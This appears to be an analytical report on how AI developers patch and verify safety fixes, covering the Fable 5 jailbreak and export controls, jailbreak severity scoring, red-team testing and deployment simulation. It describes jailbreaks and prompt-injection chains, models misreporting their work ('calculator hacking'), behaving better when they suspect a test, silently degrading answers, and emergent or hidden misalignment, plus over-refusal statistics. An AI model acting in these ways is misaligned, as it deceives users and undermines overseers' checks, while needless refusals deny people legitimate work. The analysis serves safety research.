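| July 1 | 19 | Fable returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 26 that joint work on the risks had brought "significant progress", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new safeguard may have been largely ready by then. Three days later, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the remaining obstacle was missing approvals from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. Getting permission therefore took up at least part of the last four days.

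It is harder to tell how the early days were divided between negotiation and engineering. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, so the company had good reason to start on a fix during the talks. S&P Global describes the whole period as roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations, while Anthropic describes two weeks of reviewing evidence with the government, Amazon and others. The engineering can't have taken more than 18 days, and a reasonable guess is that building and checking the fix took one to two weeks in total.

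A product with no regulator involved might have received the same classifier sooner. But some of the delay allowed for outside checking. CAISI tested the new safeguards and Amazon helped review the evidence, whereas with an ordinary patch the developer alone decides when the fix is good enough.

The return also came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to inform it of malicious activity, while Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. The notice withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a technology ends up with people who should not have it. A classifier could reduce that risk but could not restore access by itself.

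### A severity scale for deciding what to fix first

The argument over Fable lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for triaging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

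| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do as much | The output greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
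| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The capability and breadth scores measure what an attacker gains, while the weaponisation and discoverability scores measure how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem. The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or easy it is.

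On this scale, the rating of the jailbreak in Amazon's report depends on whose account is right. If Anthropic is right that widely available models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. If the technique unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, as officials told Fox Business, the gain is at or near the maximum and breadth is also high. A joint test of whether other models could do what the report describes would have settled most of the question, perhaps in days.

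Assessors may raise a jailbreak's calculated severity level but not lower it, and one reason to raise it is that no near-term mitigation exists. Suppose two jailbreaks are both calculated at CJS-2 (medium). A classifier can block one by tomorrow, but the other exploits a fundamental weakness that will take months to train away. An assessor could leave the first at medium and raise the second to high, so the severity rating can depend on where the developer can make the fix.

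The rule makes sense because a longer exposure gives attackers more time. The rule will also give some of the highest ratings to flaws that nobody can patch quickly, and those need an urgent response other than a repair. CNAS lists some of the options, including restricting access to people with verified identities and withdrawing a model from the public.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, which addresses detection, the step that took up much of the time in the other incidents.

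The draft doesn't specify who should do the scoring. A developer has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own models low, and the ban on lowering a score later doesn't prevent it from setting the score too low at the start. In June, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on models across the industry. The proposal's four axes overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a conversation or a long agent run, which matters a good deal for a serious cyberattack.

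### Weights now change every month or so

The argument for quick patches outside the model assumes that weights change slowly. Arif and colleagues estimated one or two major updates a year, which was already too low for ChatGPT in 2025, when OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each included new post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

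The pace was faster in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) compares May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, which most ChatGPT users had for everyday chats, with new versions of GPT-5.6 that replaced it on August 6. GPT-5.6 had come out only in July. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another to Luna on October 29, and the model GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 followed in November.

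Some of these monthly weight updates made the model much safer. On difficult prompts about sexual content, with no outside safeguards running, the May update cut GPT-5.5 Instant's unsafe answers from 16.4% to 1.1%. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the June update raised the share of acceptable replies from 85.2% to 96.7%. The scores don't show whether OpenAI was fixing particular reported faults.

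Anthropic's release dates are less informative because they mostly belong to different models. Anthropic released Mythos in April and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and was using Claude Opus 5 for Fable's fallbacks by August. Willison wrote about another new model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on October 7. A company that releases models this often can train new weights within months. But when Fable needed an urgent fix in June, Anthropic retrained a classifier and did not change the model's weights.

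Frequent releases shorten the wait for a trained fix, though not to zero. Suppose a fix takes L days to build and check and then goes out with the next scheduled release, and that releases come every T days. If flaws turn up at random times, the average wait after discovery is

average wait = L + T/2

If L is 14 days (an invented figure), the average wait is 29 days with monthly releases and about 105 days with releases twice a year. Most of the improvement comes from releasing more often rather than training faster. A developer could avoid the average wait of T/2 for the next scheduled release by releasing a fix on its own, but would then have to evaluate and roll out a whole model to fix one flaw.

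New weights also may not reach every product. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions of Sol and Luna. A user of either product could hear that OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 Sol and still be running the old weights under the same name.

Controls outside the model helped OpenAI keep to this schedule. In its tests, the August version of Sol did worse on sexual content than the June update it replaced. OpenAI released it with an additional safeguard outside the model that stops graphic erotic text from reaching users. Without such a safeguard, OpenAI would have had to accept the worse behaviour or postpone the release for more training.

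Weights therefore now change more often than once or twice a year, at least for the models that OpenAI hosts. Patches outside the weights aren't always quicker. Anthropic took about two months to rewrite the biology rules for Fable's classifier, and OpenAI changed the weights behind ChatGPT more than once in that time. The advantage of outside controls is clearest in an emergency, when staff need to change one behaviour within hours or days. None of the urgent fixes to GPT-4o, Grok or Fable involved retraining the main model.

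The observed times below start from different points and include different work, so they don't rank the four places by speed.

| Place of the fix | Case | Observed time | What the time included |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | GPT-4o, April 2025 | 3–4 days from the start of the rollout | Mostly detection; then hours to change the prompt, as a partial fix |
| Weights, earlier version restored | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 5 days from the start of the rollout | Detection, the decision to roll back and 24 hours of replacement; no training |
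| System prompt | Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | Detection by users and correction |
| Code that supplies the prompt | Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot | Detection and shutdown; diagnosis and repair came later |
| Access to the whole model | Fable 5, June 2026 | Just over 3 days from release; under 5 hours from the order | Detection, government intervention and suspension; no repair |
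| Classifier | Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days from suspension to return | Review, training, outside tests, negotiation and approval |
| Weights, regular updates | ChatGPT, May to August 2026 | Roughly a month between updates | The release schedule, not the time to fix a particular flaw |

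## How a fix can be checked

After Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that its retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures only whether the reported failure still occurs. People who rely on the patch also need to know whether close variants of the attack work, and whether users get the same system that testers examined. A classifier might block the reported prompt but miss a paraphrase, or block both in testing but not run in one of the company's products.

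A hosted system can easily change between the last test and the launch. It combines weights, a system prompt, several classifiers with their thresholds, and rules for how to treat different accounts, and staff can change any of these in that time.

### What testers can establish in each place

The evidence that a fix works can be strongest when the fix is a narrow harness rule. Suppose a rule allows or blocks each of five mail actions based on whether the recipient is inside the company, whether the user has approved, and whether the message contains untrusted data. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations. A test can run all 40 in a moment, and the result holds until someone changes the code. If a rule has too many possible inputs to list, engineers can sometimes prove that it works, as Garby and colleagues did for their information-flow rules.

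Either kind of evidence covers only the rule itself. The 40 tests rely on the software recognising an outside address and on mail having no other way out. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how checking flaws separately can miss the danger they pose in combination. In July 2025, CAISI began testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and found two software vulnerabilities. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

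For a classifier, a tester can run labelled examples and count the misses and false alarms. The resulting error rate is only as good as the examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports on a monitor that rates misbehaviour by the company's own coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts it had labelled as level 3, and the monitor caught the misbehaviour in 97.6% of the 210 runs. Because the runs covered only 21 different cases, the figure is better evidence of the monitor's consistency than of the range of misbehaviour it can catch.

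OpenAI also tried to measure how the monitor would handle misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. Researchers removed a category from the instructions and reran that category's examples. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4, so they might have missed most cases of an unfamiliar kind. Few developers publish such a direct test of whether a control covers variants. OpenAI was working on extra stages that would pass unusual cases at the lower levels to a reviewer.

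Testers can check a fix to a prompt or to weights only by sampling the model's behaviour. A reviewer can read a system prompt and confirm that the new sentence is there, but has to try it on the model to learn whether it has any effect. Nobody can find a refusal by reading billions of weights. The same prompt can also get different replies on different runs. If a jailbreak still works 20% of the time after a patch, a single replay will miss it 80% of the time, and ten replays will all miss it about 11% of the time. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would in use, which makes behavioural checks of weights less informative. OpenAI found signs of such suspicion in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

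### What 300 clean trials prove

Testers often report that an attack failed every time they tried it. How much this proves depends on the number of tries. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in 20.

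| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. An imperfect grader also raises the bound. If an automated judge detects only 80% of harmful replies, 300 trials with no detected failures give a bound of 1.25%. Near-copies of one prompt don't count as independent trials, so 300 light rewordings of a single attack may provide little more evidence than a handful of different attacks.

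The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. This is reasonable for accidents, such as a coding agent overwriting files, because the agent will get roughly the same mix of tasks next week as last week. Attackers break the assumption because they choose their requests. If 1% of the ways of phrasing a harmful request get past a safeguard, an attacker who tries phrasings at random will find a working one after about 100 attempts on average. The attacker can then keep using it, so the safeguard's failure rate against that person rises from 1% to nearly 100%. Attackers can also write kinds of prompts that weren't in the test set, which the bound doesn't cover.

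For this reason, a test that finds no failures supports a narrower claim than a proof that rules them out. CaMeL let through none of the 629 attacks in one comparison, which alone puts its failure rate below about 0.5% for attacks like those. The guarantee about its tool calls is a better reason to trust it against new attacks, within the limits of that guarantee. Without such a guarantee, testers of jailbreak defences often report how many hours a skilled attacker needed, because a failure rate on fixed prompts would be misleading.

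### The GPT-5.5 fix that UK AISI could not verify

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows how an attacker's choice of prompt affects whether safeguards hold. According to OpenAI, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak before the launch with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the system on every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent.

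OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and gave UK AISI a new version to test. A configuration problem in that version kept UK AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI doesn't describe the problem, which may have been mundane. The model went on sale without independent confirmation that even the reported jailbreak no longer worked.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate groups of outside experts who had attacked the cybersecurity safeguards. The final launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak from those campaigns that OpenAI had verified. This is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but the system card gives no result for UK AISI's own attack on the final configuration, so readers have to infer from the other campaigns that the updates worked.

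The biology tests had a milder form of the same problem. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and 9, two weeks before the launch. The released model differed slightly from both, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on it. Outside testers need time, and developers keep changing a model until it ships, so some gap is hard to avoid unless the developer freezes the system or pays for a second round of testing.

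### Repeated rounds of testing in 2025

OpenAI and UK AISI had handled this better the year before. They began working together on safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and were still doing so when OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked the new version. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and its fixes included changes to the product's code and to how it enforced its policies, as well as further training of classifiers.

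OpenAI also built special configurations for the testers and let them switch off some of the protections. If three layers would each stop an attack, a tester who sees the attack fail can't tell whether the newly patched layer did anything. Switching off the other two shows whether the patched layer stops the attack by itself. The tester still has to attack the complete system as well, because that is what users get.

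The tests of the complete system were especially useful. UK AISI found ways to get harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it was never run on that material, so OpenAI changed the product's configuration instead. A high score on the classifier's test set would not have revealed the problem.

By the end, UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing an attack. The evidence therefore supports the claim that attacks became harder to carry out, but not that they stopped working. Testing of GPT-5.6 a year later also found new jailbreaks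 in every round. Even so, a developer learns more about variants from repeated rounds than from a single retest, because the testers adapt each attack to the latest fix.

Such rounds are expensive, and few fixes go through them. For instance, CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards only after the government had forced the model offline.

### Replaying old jailbreaks

Regression tests take much less work. In ordinary software, an engineer who fixes a bug saves a test that would have caught it, and that test then runs automatically on every later version. OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra with the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods.

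Automatically rerunning saved attacks helps catch old fixes that a new set of weights may have undone. With new weights every month or so, staff could hardly recheck each past report by hand. The saved attacks also let a developer compare the controls in the weights with those in the scaffolding. If an old jailbreak gets past the model's trained refusals but a classifier stops it, the system as a whole passes, and staff know that the trained refusals have become weaker.

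However, a model can pass a test on saved jailbreaks even if the patch doesn't work. An attacker wrote each saved prompt for an older system, often after many adjustments, so it may fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to the patch. A developer who trains on the saved jailbreaks can also produce a model that recognises those prompts and little else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company paired the old jailbreaks with new rounds of automated red-teaming, which searches for attacks on the current model. A middle course would be to save the method of each attack and use it to generate new prompts for every release, much as RapidResponseBench tested its patches on requests that the defender had not seen.

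### Replaying ordinary conversations

Many failures occur without an attacker. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, appeared in everyday conversations, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company now uses deployment simulation to look for such faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. One automated system searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another counts the known kinds. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is public, they run the same count on its real conversations and compare the result with the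 forecast.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

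The study mainly compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on, the kind of test that OpenAI's system cards usually report. The researchers looked at categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Where both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, hardly better than chance. Across all of these categories, including those where only the simulation applied, it was right 84% of the time.

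On average, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, and it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was more accurate in 8. A patch is supposed to change a rate, so the categories with these larger changes are a better guide to how well the method can check a patch, though 11 is a small number.

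The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Users' conversations had not changed much, and the team traced most of its large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live service, particularly in how tools behaved. If the two environments had matched, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

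OpenAI's simulations have since come closer to the real rates. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, so that errors common to both would largely cancel, and forecast that violations of its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. This removes some of the method's value, since its main attraction is that anyone with the data can check the forecast later.

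OpenAI's published forecasts cover the model's own replies without the classifiers around it, so they can test a change to the weights but not a new classifier. The forecasting method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic and attackers keep inventing them, so a good forecast isn't evidence that a jailbreak patch works.

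Outsiders, such as auditors, can run a less accurate version of this check on any company's model. When OpenAI replaced its private records with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to detect a large change in a common fault.

### What outsiders can see

An auditor testing a hosted model from outside needs to see when a safeguard has acted. For a few days in June 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could see this for Fable 5's hidden limits on help with developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's description of these limits. The safeguard made Fable's answers less useful by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or applying small trained adjustments to the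 model. It did not refuse requests or switch to another model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

A user who triggered the safeguard got a weaker answer that looked like Fable's best effort, which made every outside check harder. Testers measuring Fable's skill at this kind of work would have underestimated it without knowing why, and they would have found no refusals to count. Customers couldn't report false positives because they couldn't tell when one had occurred. Outsiders had to trust Anthropic's statement that false positives were very rare.

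*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's practical reason for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release Fable quickly while blocking little harmless work. This reasoning has some merit, because attackers learn from each visible refusal that their last attempt failed, and they use that information to improve the next one.

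Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't, Fortune reported. Anthropic conceded within two days of the launch, saying users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and companies that use Fable through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

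The announcement did not specify whether the visible safeguard was less robust than Anthropic had wanted or blocked more harmless requests. But a company that uses Fable can now count its blocked requests, identify the harmless ones and check whether the next update still blocks them.

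## What a fix breaks elsewhere

A company that counts its blocked requests can see when a classifier stops harmless work. A patch can also do damage that nobody thought to check for. Training a model to refuse harmful questions can make it worse at mathematics, and a system prompt instruction to keep replies short can make it write worse code.

### Why training one answer changes others

A model produces all its answers with the same weights, so a developer can't train one answer in isolation. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse a harmful prompt x. A small training step also changes the probability that the model refuses any other prompt z, by roughly

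change in log P(refuse z) ≈ η × (g(x) · g(z))

Here η is the step size, and g(x) is a list of how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of refusing x. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

In an invented model with two weights and a step size of 0.1, g is (2, 1) for the harmful prompt, (1.8, 0.5) for the harmless programming question "How do I kill a Python process?", and (0.1, −0.1) for a question about the capital of Peru. One training step on the harmful prompt raises the log-probability of refusal by 0.50 for that prompt, 0.41 for the programming question and 0.01 for the geography question. The log-probability of refusing the programming question rises 82% as much as for the harmful prompt, even though the model wasn't trained on that question.

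*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this kind of overlap during safety training of a small Qwen model. The overlap between toxic prompts and harmless ones that merely looked toxic stayed high throughout, so refusals spread to the harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this spread to innocent phrases in harmful training examples, which the model also learns to refuse. Taking these phrases into account during training gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

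Developers also benefit from the overlap. GPT-6 Astra's restraint carried over to a hacking test even though OpenAI had built no training environment for it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on how fine-tuning can cause unwanted behavior elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect, which Betley's team called emergent misalignment.

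Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Comparing the model's activations before and after training, they found that a pattern they named the "toxic persona" had become stronger. In ordinary text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them.

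One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens a character who would write bad code, along with that character's other habits, because doing so makes the training answers more likely.

The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team measured the original misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

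The misalignment appeared late in training. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which it still behaved normally. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping there avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of performance on the task. A developer who trains a narrow fix therefore has good reason to save checkpoints, test each on unrelated questions, and stop early.

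Fine-tuning on harmless data can also do damage, though of a milder kind than training on insecure code. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models fine-tuned on three public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Refusals weakened in 54 of 63 runs, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 15 to 22 percentage points, depending on the collection. Training on narrow tasks such as school mathematics mostly left refusals intact, but in one model it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

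Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart, so a developer who repeats a training run can't assume it will have the same side effects. The models' activations still contained the information needed to recognize a harmful request, since a simple linear readout could pick one out. An activation probe might keep working after the model's refusals have weakened.

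### How much further training reverses it

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

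The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from another field may suppress the spread while leaving more of the original fault.

Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They trained the misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it looked almost normal on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in its earlier coding work, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

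Mixing good and bad data from the start hid the problem more thoroughly. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python formatting. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. A developer checking a fix would have to include prompts related to fish to find this problem.

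The repair may also have been fast partly because of an incidental feature of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

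A fix developed for one model can increase misalignment in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an attempt to remove misalignment by cancelling a direction in a model's activations. The direction came from a model trained on insecure code, and cancelling it in a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice made that copy more misaligned. Cancelling the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment.

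### Lost reasoning and needless refusals

The damage from safety training itself is easier to measure. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They made five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the data had a short, fixed line of reasoning before each refusal, and the other had long reasoning.

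| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Accuracy on the MATH500 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% | 65.2% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% | 91.6% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% | 87.4% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training, probably because 1,000 examples with little reasoning taught it to reason less about everything. The longer examples lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO, they lowered the score on a science test by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

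In the second row of the table, the damage runs the other way, and training for reasoning more than tripled the harmful answers. Neither kind of damage is inevitable. Huang and colleagues used small data sets containing only refusals, with no mathematics mixed in to preserve the skill, which a large developer would be unlikely to do. Later methods such as *SAVeR²* (2026) aim to leave reasoning intact by rewarding safe answers during reinforcement learning and selecting training examples of moderate difficulty.

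Over-refusal also varies far more between models than a fixed trade-off with harmful compliance would suggest. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless prompts, and these rates were almost unrelated to how often the models complied with the harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complying with 0.16% of the harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest refusal rate on harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

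The models are fairly small and old, and the prompts were meant to provoke mistakes, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The near-zero correlation is more useful because it suggests that a model's needless refusals depend mostly on how carefully its developer trained it, and that a developer who sees them rise after a fix shouldn't accept them as necessary for safety. One model in the study, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

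### What a small false-positive rate means at scale

A classifier outside the model doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its abilities in mathematics and everything else. The damage it does is mostly false positives, which can outnumber the harmful requests it catches when such requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones (999,900 × 0.0005).

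| False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Even with the better classifier, five out of six blocked requests are harmless. Making it stricter soon blocks many more of them. If raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% also raised the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%, the operator would stop four more harmful requests a day and about 9,500 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if each of the four might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not be if they asked for a flaw that every scanner already detects.

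The longer the task, the more likely a user is to encounter a false alarm. If a coding agent sends 100 requests in a session and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of sessions will have at least one. If the chance per request is 1%, 63% of sessions will. In practice, false alarms cluster by subject, so most people will see fewer than this and a few will see many.

Claude Fable 5 is an example of that clustering. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this as a 5% false-positive rate and reported far more interruptions in their own tests. But Anthropic's figure counts every session in which a safeguard stepped in, rightly or wrongly, across all kinds of users. A novelist may never see a block, while the practitioner's team saw them often because the classifier reacted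 to routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw.

### Fable's safety margin

Anthropic chose much of this friction. Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. A wide margin leaves room for error when the company isn't yet sure how reliable a new classifier will be.

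Anthropic had a further reason in biology, where the same work can serve medicine and weapons. It gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. A classifier that allowed requests from every plausible researcher would allow theirs too.

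Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's findings on Fable in June, thinks such fixes hinder cybersecurity defenders too much. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she argues that defenders need the newest models to find flaws and write test scripts for them, as the Amazon researchers did. Defenders use these scripts to check that a software patch works, but an attacker can turn the same scripts into an attack. On this view, blocking the technique would also make the model worse at finding bugs and testing patches. Alex Stamos complained to Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

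The June patch partly supports the argument because it also flagged more harmless coding, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. However, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Blocking work that Opus 4.8 could also do therefore hindered defenders little, but it hindered attackers little too, which weakens the case for blocking that work.

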